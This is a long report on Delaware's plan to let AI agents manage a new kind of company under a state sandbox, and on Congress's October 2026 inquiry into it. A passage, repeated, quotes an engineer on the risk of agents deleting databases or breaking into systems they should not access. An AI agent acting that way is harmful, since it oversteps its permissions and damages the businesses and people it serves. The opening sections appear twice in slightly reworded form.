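# Delaware officials' response to the October 2026 House Oversight inquiry on AI-run companies

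## Delaware's company business and the officials who oversee it

Delaware officials are preparing a law that would let an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, manage a new kind of company under state supervision. On October 26, 2026, James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Governor Matt Meyer in a letter for documents about this Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). It is harder to establish how Delaware's officials replied and whether the letter changed their plan.

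### What a company is in law

In law, a company is a person separate from the people who own it. It can own a warehouse, sign a lease and borrow money in its own name, and when it breaks a contract, the other side sues the company. If its owners sell their shares, the company still holds the lease and owes the loan.

Most Delaware companies are limited liability companies, or LLCs. Founders create an LLC by filing a certificate with the Secretary of State, which makes it "a separate legal entity" under the Delaware Code. Its owners are called members, and its manager is whoever their agreement names to run it. Members and managers must be "persons," which the Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* defines as human beings, partnerships, trusts, corporations, governments and other entities. The definition does not mention software, so on a plain reading an AI agent cannot hold the title of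 manager in an LLC today. Under the Delaware plan, the agent would hold that title in an AIC.

How much this would change in practice is debatable. John Nay, founder of the legal AI company Norm Ai, argued in a 2023 essay in *Science* that the laws of several states do not clearly stop an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) repeats the point as a reason to legislate. Both readings can be right. For instance, an LLC's members could name a human manager to carry out whatever a program decides.

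The "limited liability" in an LLC's name refers to its liability shield. Under the Delaware Code, an LLC's debts, whether from a contract or an injury, belong to the LLC alone, and no member or manager owes them "solely by reason of" holding that role. If an LLC with $50,000 in the bank and no insurance runs a delivery van that does $200,000 of harm, the injured person can collect the $50,000 but can't take the member's house or savings, so the other $150,000 goes unpaid.

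The word "solely" matters because a member or manager can still be liable for other reasons. A member who was driving the van badly is liable as the driver. Members can also agree to guarantee the company's debts. A court can set the shield aside, which lawyers call piercing the veil, if the company is a sham that exists to commit fraud. MG+M's *The Delaware LLC is Not a Corporation*, a law firm article, argues that courts should not hold missing corporate formalities, such as minutes and formal meetings, against an LLC, since Delaware LLCs lack them by design.

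A person can be the sole member of an LLC without contributing money or promising to, unless the LLC's own agreement requires it. The owner decides how much money to put into the company, subject to whatever its creditors can get the owner to agree to. An AIC would be stricter, at least on paper, because its sole member would lose limited liability by failing to keep the company adequately capitalized.

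The liability shield matters more when an LLC's manager is an AI. If a human manager acts recklessly, the victim can often sue that manager personally, whatever the company is worth. When the manager is a program, there may be no such person to sue. The victim could then seek money only from the company, from its member in exceptional cases, and perhaps from the firm that built the software.

### AI agents and regulatory sandboxes

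Sunita Chandrasekaran, a University of Delaware computer scientist who sits on the state panel behind the draft bill, told Spotlight Delaware in June 2026 that generative AI answers questions, while an AI agent is the "doer." The bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is headed for the Delaware General Assembly. It defines an AI agent as software that perceives its surroundings, makes its own decisions and acts on them to reach set goals, without routine human supervision.

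Some shops already work roughly this way. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a small store in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An AI agent named Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices, and hires the staff. Delaware's proposal would also legally recognize the agent as manager. Kevin Bhimani, a software engineer on Chandrasekaran's team, mentioned the risks that agents could email the wrong person, delete a whole database, or break into systems they shouldn't access.

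A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited test in which selected companies operate under supervision while officials waive some rules. It lets companies try something the law does not yet provide for and gives the state evidence before it writes permanent rules. At first, AICs would exist only inside such a sandbox, for about two and a half years, and criminal and consumer-protection law would still apply. It is unclear which rules Delaware would waive. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the panel, told Spotlight Delaware that the state would find out when companies applied.

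### What companies are worth to Delaware

Delaware has about a million residents and more than twice as many companies. The figures below come from the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Annual Report Statistics*. Entity counts are for the end of each calendar year, and revenue figures cover the state's fiscal year.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All business entities | 2,070,347 | 2,157,482 | 2,287,728 |
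| LLCs among them | 1,489,299 | 1,560,938 | 1,653,329 |
| State revenue from the Division ($ million) | 2,058.5 | 2,006.5 | 2,050.4 |

Nearly all of that money comes from annual taxes on companies, and the rest comes from filing fees. Spotlight Delaware (2026) puts the total at about a third of state revenue and describes it as the usual explanation for why Delaware has no sales tax. The $2.1 billion that officials expected from companies is closer to 29 percent of the $7.3 billion limit on the state budget that began in July 2026. The share reaches a third with the nearly $400 million a year from unclaimed property, such as dormant accounts and uncashed dividends, which Rick Geisenberger, a former state finance secretary, called a closely related source.

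The table also shows that the number of entities grew by about 10 percent in two years while revenue did not grow at all. Three-quarters of the new entities were LLCs, but the industry's contribution to the budget comes mainly from the franchise tax on corporations. Geisenberger told the state's revenue forecasting panel in May 2026 that back-to-back flat years in a strong stock market were "totally unprecedented."

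That meeting took place during a public argument about whether companies were leaving Delaware. Elon Musk moved Tesla and SpaceX out of the state after he lost a dispute in its courts over a lucrative contract, and Dell, Coinbase and Dropbox have since left too. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez complained to the panel of "conjecture, misinformation, and exaggeration." Her complaint was fair as far as money is concerned, because Delaware caps a corporation's annual payment at $250,000. Losing twenty companies of Tesla's size would therefore cost the state at most $5 million a year, about a quarter of one percent of the total. Saul Ewing's *Reassessing "DExit"*, another law firm's analysis, also calls the fears overstated, though the firm advises companies on Delaware law and is not a neutral judge.

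I would guess that most officials, like most critics, worry more that Delaware could stop being the default choice. Founders choose it largely because their lawyers and investors expect it, and that expectation could weaken if a series of well-known companies left.

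## Delaware's company business and the officials who oversee it

Delaware officials are preparing a law that would let an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, manage a new kind of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), under state supervision. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer on October 26, 2026, to request documents about the AIC. It is harder to establish how Delaware's officials replied or whether the letter changed their plan.

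### What a company is in law

In law, a company is a person separate from its owners. It can own a warehouse, sign a lease and borrow money in its own name, and when it breaks a contract, the other side sues the company. If the owners sell the company, it still holds the lease and owes the loan.

Most Delaware companies are limited liability companies, or LLCs. Founders create an LLC by filing a certificate with the Secretary of State, which makes it "a separate legal entity" under the Delaware Code. Its owners are called members, and its manager is whoever their agreement names to run it. Members and managers must be "persons," which the Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* defines to cover human beings, partnerships, trusts, corporations, governments and other entities. The definition does not mention software, so on a plain reading an AI agent cannot hold the title of manager in an LLC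 today, though it would in an AIC.

How much that would change in practice is debatable. John Nay, founder of the legal AI company Norm Ai, co-wrote a 2023 essay in *Science* arguing that the laws of several states do not clearly stop an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, repeat the point as a reason to legislate. Both readings can be right. An LLC's members could, for instance, name a human manager who carries out whatever a program decides.

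The "limited liability" in "limited liability company" refers to the liability shield. Under the Delaware Code, an LLC's debts belong to the LLC alone, whether they come from a contract or an injury, and no member or manager owes them "solely by reason of" holding that role. Suppose an LLC with $50,000 in the bank and no insurance runs a delivery van that causes $200,000 of harm. The injured person can collect the $50,000 but can't take the member's house or savings, so the other $150,000 goes unpaid.

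The word "solely" means that a member or manager can still be liable for some other reason. A member who was driving the van badly is liable as the driver. Members can also agree to take on the company's debts. And a court can set the shield aside, which lawyers call piercing the veil, if a company is a sham that exists to commit fraud. The law firm MG+M's article *The Delaware LLC is Not a Corporation* argues that courts should not hold missing corporate formalities against an LLC, since Delaware LLCs lack them by design.

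A person can also be the sole member of an LLC without contributing money or promising to, unless the LLC's own agreement requires it. The owner decides how much money stands behind the company, subject to whatever its creditors manage to insist on. An AIC would be stricter, at least on paper, because its one member would lose the liability shield by failing to keep the company adequately capitalized.

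The liability shield matters more in an LLC managed by an AI than in an ordinary one. When a human manager does something reckless, the victim can often sue that person for their own conduct, whatever the company is worth. When the manager is a program, there may be no such person to sue. The victim can then seek money only from the company, from its member in exceptional cases, and perhaps from the firm that built the software.

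### AI agents and regulatory sandboxes

Sunita Chandrasekaran, a University of Delaware computer scientist who sits on the state panel behind the draft bill, told Spotlight Delaware in June 2026 that generative AI answers questions, while an AI agent is the "doer." The draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is headed for the Delaware General Assembly. It defines an AI agent as software that perceives its surroundings, makes its own decisions and acts on them to reach set goals, without routine human supervision.

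At least one shop already works roughly this way. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a small store in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An AI agent named Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires the staff. Delaware's proposal would also legally recognize the agent as manager. Kevin Bhimani, a software engineer on Chandrasekaran's team, mentioned mundane risks, such as an email to the wrong person or the deletion of a whole database, as well as agents hacking into systems.

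A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited test in which selected companies operate under supervision while officials waive some rules. It lets companies try something the law does not yet provide for and gives the state evidence before it writes permanent rules. For about the first two and a half years, AICs would exist only inside such a sandbox, and criminal and consumer-protection law would still apply. It is unclear which rules Delaware would waive. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the panel, told Spotlight Delaware that the state would find out when companies applied.

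### What companies are worth to Delaware

Delaware has about a million residents and more than twice as many companies. The figures below come from the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Annual Report Statistics*. Entity counts cover calendar years, and revenue covers the state's fiscal years.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All business entities | 2,070,347 | 2,157,482 | 2,287,728 |
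| LLCs among them | 1,489,299 | 1,560,938 | 1,653,329 |
| State revenue from the Division ($ million) | 2,058.5 | 2,006.5 | 2,050.4 |

Nine-tenths of that money is taxes on companies, and the rest is fees. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported in May that it makes up about a third of state revenue and is usually given as the reason Delaware has no sales tax. That share is slightly high. The $2.1 billion that officials expected from companies is about 29 percent of the $7.3 billion limit on the state budget that began in July 2026. The share reaches a third if it includes unclaimed property, such as dormant accounts and uncashed dividends, which brings in nearly $400 million a year. Rick Geisenberger, a former state finance secretary, called unclaimed property a closely related source.

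The table also shows that the number of entities grew by about 10 percent in two years while revenue did not grow. Three-quarters of the net growth was in LLCs, but the industry's contribution to the budget depends mainly on the franchise tax on corporations. Geisenberger told the state's revenue forecasting panel in May that back-to-back flat years in a strong stock market were "totally unprecedented." It was the panel's first meeting since Meyer dismissed a member who had questioned the lack of data on the industry.

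A public argument about whether companies were leaving Delaware lay behind the argument over data. Elon Musk moved Tesla and SpaceX out of the state after he lost a dispute over a lucrative contract in its courts, and Dell, Coinbase and Dropbox have since left too. Patibanda-Sanchez complained to the panel of "conjecture, misinformation, and exaggeration." She had a fair point about the money. Delaware caps a corporation's annual payment at $250,000, so twenty departures of Tesla's size would cost at most $5 million a year, about a quarter of one percent of the total. Saul Ewing's *Reassessing "DExit"*, another law firm's analysis, also calls the fears overstated, though the firm advises companies on Delaware law and is hardly neutral. Many founders choose Delaware because their lawyers and investors expect it, and the larger danger is probably that a run of famous departures could weaken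 that expectation.

The AIC is a possible new product for the state. Patibanda-Sanchez said in June that a new entity form would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues." The revenue would be small during the test. The draft bill sets an annual tax of $1,000 per AIC, so a thousand of them would bring in $1 million, compared with $2 billion from everything else. The benefit depends on AICs leaving the sandbox and becoming a permanent form that tens of thousands of founders choose. She has said she wants the law to make the form permanent if the test goes well.

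### The people who could answer Congress

Comer addressed his letter to Meyer, who can sign or veto bills, though a three-fifths vote of each house overrides a veto. Meyer can also help shape bills before they pass. State of Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026) describes two privacy bills of September 2026 as a collaboration with the attorney general and lawmakers.

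The governor's strongest hold on the AIC plan, though, would be his power to make appointments. The draft bill would create a state body, the sandbox committee, to decide which companies to admit. The governor would choose four of its ten voting members and could remove them at will. The Secretary of State, whom the governor also appoints, would chair the committee and choose two more. Seven of the ten votes would therefore belong to the governor's appointees or the Secretary's, and the committee would need only six to act.

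Patibanda-Sanchez is more involved in the plan than anyone else in government. Her department includes the Division of Corporations, which handles company filings. She presented the AIC to the public in the July article with Nay, whose company leads the public-private partnership developing the framework. If the bill passes, she would run the sandbox day to day, set the minimum capital for an AIC and be able to suspend a test immediately. It is a little uncomfortable for the same official to promote a program, count on its revenue and police it. Her involvement makes her department the most likely place to find the records that Comer wanted.

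Delaware's voters elect Attorney General Kathy Jennings, so she does not owe her job to Meyer. She would have one vote on the sandbox committee, would take complaints from consumers, and could ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to dissolve an AIC. She was already active on AI. Eleven days before Comer's letter, Delaware joined other states in a court filing raising concerns about a chatbot company's safety and privacy practices and calling for protections for children, according to State of Delaware News' *AG Jennings seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026).

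None of these officials can create the AIC without the General Assembly, Delaware's legislature. Because the bill would impose a tax, the state constitution requires approval from three-fifths of the members elected to each house, which is 25 of 41 in the House and 13 of 21 in the Senate. Legislators have backed the general idea before. BillSponsor's *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7* (2025) records no votes in either chamber against the resolution that ordered work on a sandbox. But that resolution called for drawing up a framework, which was easier to support than a bill allowing companies with AI managers.

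The General Assembly sits from January to the end of June, so it was out of session when Comer wrote in late October. Quinn reported that nobody had introduced the bill as of November 19. The delay was not a reaction to Congress, since State Representative Cyndie Romer had told Spotlight Delaware in June that legislators would not consider the proposal until 2027. WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*, from September 30, also gave January as the expected date. The draft still carries the heading of the 153rd General Assembly (2025 and 2026), but the 154th will take it up in January, with any new members elected in November.

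The draft came from the Delaware AI Commission, an advisory body. Under the Delaware Code's *Delaware Artificial Intelligence (AI) Commission* subchapter, the commission has 23 voting members, including the Secretary of State, the attorney general and the chief justice, and can only make recommendations on legislation. It must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report by December 31, which would be a natural place to explain publicly where the plan stands.

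The Sandbox Subcommittee, which the Delaware AI Commission formed after the 2025 resolution, did the detailed work, according to the commission's *Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission Annual Report 2025* (2025). Callahan, its chair, is a former tech entrepreneur. The commission's *Subcommittees* list has fifteen names, including Romer, State Representative Krista Griffith, State Senator Brian Pettyjohn and Owen Lefkon from the attorney general's office. It also includes Travis Laster, a judge on the Court of Chancery, which under the draft would hear every dispute over an AIC's test transactions. The legislature, the courts and the attorney general's office therefore all had members on the subcommittee, and any of them could in principle tell Congress something about how the draft took shape.

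Delaware's legislators customarily leave the drafting of company law to private corporate lawyers, who work mainly through the State Bar Association. The Delaware Division of Corporations counts the association among the institutions that develop and administer that law. The principal drafter of this bill was John Mark Zeberkiewicz of Richards, Layton & Finger, a Wilmington firm. He told Spotlight Delaware that the bill's liability shield would work as in any LLC, so that owners "are not automatically liable" for the company's debts. He would have no vote on the bill, but few people are better placed to explain its liability terms.

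## How the plan for AI-run companies was made, 2025 to October 2026

The plan began as a joint resolution, which both chambers of the Delaware General Assembly pass and the governor signs. *House Joint Resolution 7* (HJR 7, 2025) directed the Delaware AI Commission to work with the Secretary of State on a sandbox framework for testing technologies that use AI agents. It did not open a sandbox or create a new kind of company, either of which would need a separate law.

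Legislators introduced HJR 7 on June 25, 2025, according to the legislative tracker Open States (*HJR 7*, 2025). The House passed it the next day with 40 votes and one seat vacant, and all 21 senators voted for it on June 30. Meyer signed it on July 23.

Three Democrats and two Republicans sponsored the resolution, according to BillTrack50's *DE HJR7* (2025). The Republicans, Brian Pettyjohn and Jeff Spiegelman, were their party's whips in the state Senate and House. Spiegelman seems to have liked the idea partly as a way to loosen regulation. In the state's press release on the signing, Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025), he said he hoped success with AI would lead the state to use sandboxes more widely as it reviewed its rules for other industries. The idea had Republican support in Delaware more than a year before Comer, a Republican congressman, objected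 to what came of it.

In the press release, the governor's office also promised that the commission would "draft comprehensive legislation for the General Assembly by January 2026." BillTrack50's machine-written summary mentions only a written report of findings and recommendations, due by January 2, 2026. The summary is more specific and may be closer to the resolution's wording.

At this stage the plan was broader and vaguer than the one Comer later asked about. In the press release, the governor's office described a supervised testing ground for AI tools in corporate governance, biotechnology, healthcare, chemicals and financial services, but did not mention companies with AI managers.

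### The commission's vote and the first doubts

Two days after Meyer signed the resolution, the commission voted to go ahead with the project, which legislators had already assigned to it. Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox* places the vote at a Friday quarterly meeting shortly after the signing, and the commission's only meeting that summer was on Friday, July 25, 2025.

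State Representative Krista Griffith, who chairs the commission and was the main sponsor of HJR 7, told the meeting that the framework could eventually serve many sectors but that corporate governance would come first. Patibanda-Sanchez then asked whether the state should let an AI agent start an LLC, a question that pointed toward the AIC. She said an agent could perhaps raise money or buy companies but probably could not start an LLC, because Delaware's rules have various "human touches" built into them. "We've realized that we have way more questions than any kind of answer," she told the commission.

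Callahan, who later chaired the Sandbox Subcommittee, said at the same meeting that a sandbox would have regulators "and the public, involved from the start." The public had some access. For example, the Delaware AI Commission listed an hour-long subcommittee meeting on October 1, 2025, among its upcoming public meetings. But some of the early work took place outside such meetings.

### From the Secretary's group to a draft bill

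By December 2025 Patibanda-Sanchez had formed her own group to investigate how a sandbox might be structured, according to the Delaware AI Commission's *Annual Report 2025*, which Griffith sent to Meyer and legislative leaders on December 22. Griffith reported that the Secretary had updated the subcommittee on the group's work, and that the subcommittee would spend the "coming weeks" turning those ideas into potential draft legislation.

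The report has only one paragraph on the sandbox and does not name the group's members or describe the structure they were considering. This is a significant gap because the group apparently supplied the ideas for the bill the subcommittee was to write. The group's membership and papers would be more useful than the subcommittee's minutes for finding out whether a company influenced the plan early on.

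Eleven days before the January 2 deadline, the commission had ideas but had not produced a bill. Griffith's report might count as the written report described in BillTrack50's summary, since it went to the governor and legislative leaders in time. But it contained no findings or recommendations about the sandbox, so it would barely meet the requirement.

In July 2025 the governor's office promised a draft in a little over five months. The draft that became public is stamped June 2, 2026, about five months late. Officials do not seem to have explained the delay publicly, but the most likely reason is that the job had grown. A sandbox that waives a few rules for existing companies can be fairly simple, but the Delaware General Assembly draft runs to 36 pages and has to cover everything that can happen to a new kind of company, including what its creditors can claim when it closes.

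Comer wrote his letter almost five months after the date on that draft. The project was running late long before his inquiry, so a slow pace after October 2026 is weak evidence that the inquiry delayed it.

### "On it!"

In April 2026, during the drafting, the investor Mark Cuban posted on X that a US state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to hold a steady value. Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to Delaware's sandbox initiative, Spotlight Delaware reported in June.

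Meyer was probably advertising a project that was already under way. Cuban cannot have prompted the sandbox, which was nine months old by then. The Secretary of State had asked about AI agents and LLCs the previous July, and her group had been working on a structure since at least December. Cuban could in principle still have influenced the AIC itself, since the December report does not mention a new type of company and the June draft is built around one.

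His reply obscured how Delaware's project differed from Cuban's proposal. Cuban wanted a state to let anyone form such a company, while Delaware was preparing a test in which a committee would choose the companies and the state could shut them down.

Nobody has established who, if anyone, asked Delaware for the plan. Spotlight Delaware wrote at the end of June that it was not immediately clear whether a large company or lobbying group had done so. In the July 2025 press release, the governor's office said the program was "already" attracting top technology firms on the West Coast and urged interested companies to contact the Secretary of State's office, but it did not name the firms. They may have helped inspire the resolution if they were in touch with the state before it passed, or they may have been only potential customers who called after hearing about it. Whether Comer's later suspicion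 of hidden influence is correct depends on which of these happened, and the public evidence so far fits either.

### Norm Ai's part

Spotlight Delaware's long article of June 30 does not mention Norm Ai, which soon became the plan's most visible private backer. Norm Ai is based in New York, so it was probably not one of the West Coast firms in the press release. It builds AI systems with laws and regulations encoded in them, and its clients manage more than $30 trillion in assets, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*. *Norm Ai nabs $120M at $1.2B valuation* (Dotson, 2026) reported on July 7 that the company had just raised $120 million from investors.

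Six days later *Fortune* published the article in which Norm Ai's chief executive, John Nay, and Patibanda-Sanchez introduced the AIC to a national audience. The version usually cited is dated July 14, but the article first appeared on the afternoon of July 13 under the headline *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). By the next morning the headline named only Delaware as proposing the AIC. The article's argument was unchanged, and editors usually write headlines, so the change may mean little. Norm Ai did not play down its role when it reposted the essay on its own website, where it presented the essay as the announcement of "Norm Ai's partnership with the state of Delaware."

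It is unclear exactly what the partnership does. In the article, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that Norm Ai leads a public-private partnership to develop "the framework for industry engagement with AICs," and they invited companies that build AI agents to join. "Industry engagement" could mean a set of technical standards, a series of meetings, or software that every AIC would eventually need. The article includes no budget, contract or list of other partners.

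WHYY later asked the Delaware Department of State, which Patibanda-Sanchez runs, whether the state was paying Norm Ai and what written agreements they had. The department declined to answer these and WHYY's other questions about the proposal, eleven weeks after Patibanda-Sanchez had put her name to the partnership with the company. The refusal does not show that the state paid Norm Ai. The company may well be working for free, since it sells compliance software and benefits from helping to set the rules for a new market.

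The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objected soon after the article came out that the official who would run the program was promoting it with the founder of a firm that was building it. Under the draft bill, the Secretary of State would review each application and recommend whether to accept it. Any entity formed in Delaware could apply, so she could be reviewing applications from Norm Ai's clients, or from Norm Ai itself through a Delaware subsidiary. Norm Ai could also benefit without applying. A company with no human manager would have to obey the law and keep a log of its activities, and Norm Ai sells, roughly, software that helps AI agents follow rules.

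In the Secretary's defense, the article identified Nay as Norm Ai's chief executive and told readers that "one of us" would sit on the committee that admits companies. The private lawyers who usually draft Delaware's company law also have paying clients. But a bar association's members represent many clients with conflicting interests, which provides some check on any one of them. A single company with a product to sell has no such check, which is a good reason to publish any agreement it has with the state.

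Patibanda-Sanchez does not appear to have answered this objection before Comer wrote. Her closest reply addressed a different criticism, about liability. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Bloomberg Law that he worried about "outsourcing liability." In the same article, Patibanda-Sanchez said, "We're not trying to shield liability." She said the aim was to define where liability lands when something goes wrong.

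### Who wrote the bill

Accounts conflict over who wrote the plan, mainly because they treat two documents as one. The Next Web said Patibanda-Sanchez and Nay had "co-written" the plan and that Nay's firm had helped design it. Spotlight Delaware named Zeberkiewicz, the Wilmington corporate lawyer, as the principal drafter of the legislation.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote the *Fortune* article. The bill already existed in a draft dated six weeks earlier, and there is good evidence that Zeberkiewicz led the writing of it. When Spotlight Delaware interviewed him about the bill's terms, he explained them as someone who knew the text. He had help, probably from the Division of Legislative Services, an office of the General Assembly, because each page of the draft carries the letters "DLS." Its staff would normally format a bill for the legislature, and they may have done more.

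Most likely, the Secretary's group worked out the structure, the subcommittee took it up, and Zeberkiewicz turned it into legislation with help from legislative staff. Norm Ai then took on the framework for industry and much of the publicity. Nay had been writing about AI-run companies since 2023, and he or his staff at Norm Ai could have advised the Secretary's group earlier or commented on drafts. The Next Web might have meant such work when it said the firm helped design the plan, but it gave no details. The published evidence does not establish that Norm Ai drafted the bill.

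### The case that officials made

Before the letter, officials had four main arguments for the AIC. Some were better than others.

They argued first that AI agents were already doing business and should have a form the law recognizes. "The answer is to wrap AI in legal form," Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote, because a company with an identity gives injured people a defined target for their claims. Callahan made a similar point at a meeting in June. He said the bank Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms, yet there was no clear party to hold accountable when agents caused harm. He called this a problem for "ordinary Delawareans" on the other side of the deal.

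Morgan Stanley is an odd example, though. If an agent on one of its platforms made a disastrous trade, the injured party could pursue the bank or the customer who deployed the agent. Lawyers might argue for years over which of them should pay, but both are easy to find. An AIC would owe the money itself, and its owner usually wouldn't. That is clearer, but it could leave the victim with less. The argument works better for an agent that runs on anonymous servers and has no known owner, but whoever is behind such an agent has little reason to apply to a supervised program in Delaware.

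Zeberkiewicz was franker about why companies would want to join, telling Spotlight Delaware that the incentive was the chance to test an autonomous business with a liability shield. His explanation is consistent with the one in *Fortune*, since a state can offer companies a shield in exchange for capital, records and supervision. Whether that exchange is good for the public depends on the terms of the bill.

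Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's second argument was that if the United States offers no accountable home for autonomous commerce, it will "migrate offshore" and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. They gave no example of a business that had done so. The warning is also hard to reconcile with the opening of their article, where they recalled Nay's earlier claim that nothing in the law of several states clearly stops an AI agent from running a company. If that is right, the operator of such a company can stay in the United States without an AIC.

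Other states are a more believable threat to Delaware than offshore havens. Several have passed laws that recognize businesses governed through blockchain-based software, as Quinn noted, although none of those laws specifically lets an AI agent serve as manager. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that the state would be "irresponsible to ignore this," given its lead in forming companies. Patibanda-Sanchez had expressed much the same worry to the commission in July 2025: "If we don't do it, it won't be the best product out there." This is a reasonable argument for a Secretary of State to make about Delaware's market position, but it does not show that AI-run companies would be good for the people who deal with them.

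The third argument, and the strongest of the four, was that a test should come before permanent law. Patibanda-Sanchez said in June that this was "the whole reason to test it," rather than trying the idea for the first time and "not knowing what's going to happen." Nobody has much evidence about how companies with AI managers behave, and a limited trial could produce some. Hoffman's complaint that the AIC "seems like a solution in search of a problem" is weaker against a trial than against a permanent law, because a trial that attracted few applicants would support it.

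The official who would run the trial has already said she hopes the AIC will become a permanent part of state law if AI agents prove beneficial and responsible. Neither she nor Nay explained in the article what result would count as failure. Under the draft, the whole law would expire no more than six months after the sandbox closed, and possibly on the same day, so legislators who wanted to keep the AIC would probably have to decide before they had the full results.

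The fourth argument was state revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the June meeting that Delaware would earn fees from AICs just as it does from LLCs. Her *Fortune* article, written for a national audience a few weeks later, did not mention the state's revenue.

### The timetable before the letter

The June 2 draft, which still had a blank space for the sponsor's name, came with four weeks left in the 2026 session. Legislators did not try to rush the bill through, although HJR 7 had taken only five days a year earlier. Romer, who had sponsored HJR 7 and sat on the Sandbox Subcommittee, said in June that legislators would not consider the proposal until 2027.

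Her date was for the start of debate, and officials gave no date for a vote or for the first AIC. The draft allows a rough estimate because it would require the program to start within six months of the bill's enactment. If legislators passed the bill at the end of June 2027 and Meyer signed it at once, companies could apply by the end of that December at the latest. If they passed it in January 2027 instead, the latest date would be in July.

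## What the draft bill of June 2026 would allow

The draft that legislators may take up in January has two main parts. One sets up the sandbox, and the other reads like permanent company law, although the sandbox rules override it for now. This explains some oddities in the Delaware General Assembly text, such as an AIC having "perpetual duration" under an act that expires after three years.

### Getting into the sandbox

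The permanent company-law part would let an individual own an AIC, but the sandbox part admits only entities and defines "entity" to exclude individuals. During the test, every AIC's owner would therefore be a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. In July, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez described the member as "a person or an entity," which fits the company-law part better than the sandbox part, though they may have had a later version in mind. The restriction is easy to satisfy, since anyone can form an LLC and apply through it, but it matters for liability because that LLC would also shield its own owner.

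The applicant must describe its business idea, which the draft calls an "innovation," and the idea's benefits to the public and risks to customers and bystanders. It must disclose criminal convictions, civil judgments and investigations involving itself or its key staff. It must also submit a testing plan, a plan for closing early, and proof that both it and the AIC have enough capital. It must swear that it has the technical ability to shut the agent down, but the draft does not require it to demonstrate that ability or have the agent tested by an outside party.

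The Secretary of State would have ten business days to check an application, consult other agencies and make a recommendation. The sandbox committee would normally have to decide within 30 days of the filing, though it could take another 30 days, or longer if the applicant agreed. That is quick for a part-time committee judging an autonomous system. The committee would have to decide whether the applicant understands the innovation and can test, monitor and stop it while protecting counterparties. Applicants would have to describe the public benefit, but the draft does not require the committee to weigh it. A rejected applicant could not appeal.

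The Secretary, the attorney general, the chief justice of the Delaware Supreme Court and the chair of the Delaware AI Commission would have votes. The governor would appoint two Delaware lawyers and two people with experience in AI, and the Secretary could choose anyone for the other two seats. Four legislators, one from each party in each chamber, would sit without a vote. The chief justice's seat is awkward because the Supreme Court hears appeals from the Court of Chancery and might have to rule on a company the chief justice had voted to admit. The chief justice could send a designee, but that would help only a little.

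### Which rules Delaware could waive

Each applicant would list the Delaware laws, regulations and licensing requirements it wanted to avoid. The committee could waive some or all of them, but nothing else. The agency that enforces a rule would also have to agree to waive it. If an AIC wanted to sell insurance without a license, for example, the state's insurance regulator could block the waiver. Where no agency enforces a law and people rely on private lawsuits instead, the committee alone would decide.

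It could not waive criminal law, consumer-protection law or liability for civil damages. Delaware has no power to waive federal law either.

The draft excludes only banking. "Anything that a company can do, the AIC can do as a company," Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware. Asked whether that included a small nuclear power plant, he chuckled and said "fair enough," then added that he did not believe a company would do it in the real world. A nuclear plant would need a federal license anyway, so trucking or home care would be a better test. In those businesses, the only protection would be the committee's judgment and whatever licensing rules it left in place.

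The draft is much stricter about whom an AIC could deal with. A company may test its innovation only with a "counterparty," which must be an entity, and that again excludes human beings. Read literally, an AIC could sell accounting software to a bakery that is an LLC, but not to a baker who trades under her own name. A shop like Andon Market, which sells to the public, could not take part.

It is unclear whether the drafters meant to exclude consumers as customers. The draft has AICs refer consumer-protection complaints to the attorney general, which would be odd if no consumer could be a customer. If the drafters did mean it, officials have understated one of their best safeguards. The "ordinary Delawareans" whom Callahan worried about would mostly not be parties to these deals, though an AIC could still injure them as bystanders.

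### How an AIC would operate

The member would create an AIC by filing a certificate with the company's name, its purpose, the member's name and a statement that an AI agent manages the business. An ordinary Delaware LLC does not have to name its owners in its certificate, so an AIC would disclose slightly more about its ownership. However, the named owner would be another entity, and the public filing would not have to name the people behind that entity.

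A private operating agreement would summarize the agent's "structure, abilities, and training." The member could change all of these without amending the agreement as long as the summary stayed correct. A vague summary, such as "a language model with purchasing tools," would stay correct through almost any upgrade. The committee could admit a company run by one agent and find a very different agent running it a year later, unless the committee had its own rule against such changes.

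The agent would run the business day to day. It could sign contracts, buy property and take on debts within the company's stated purpose. It could also decide to pay profits to the member if enough capital remained. If the AIC lost its agent, the member would have to run the company itself and appoint a new agent within 30 days.

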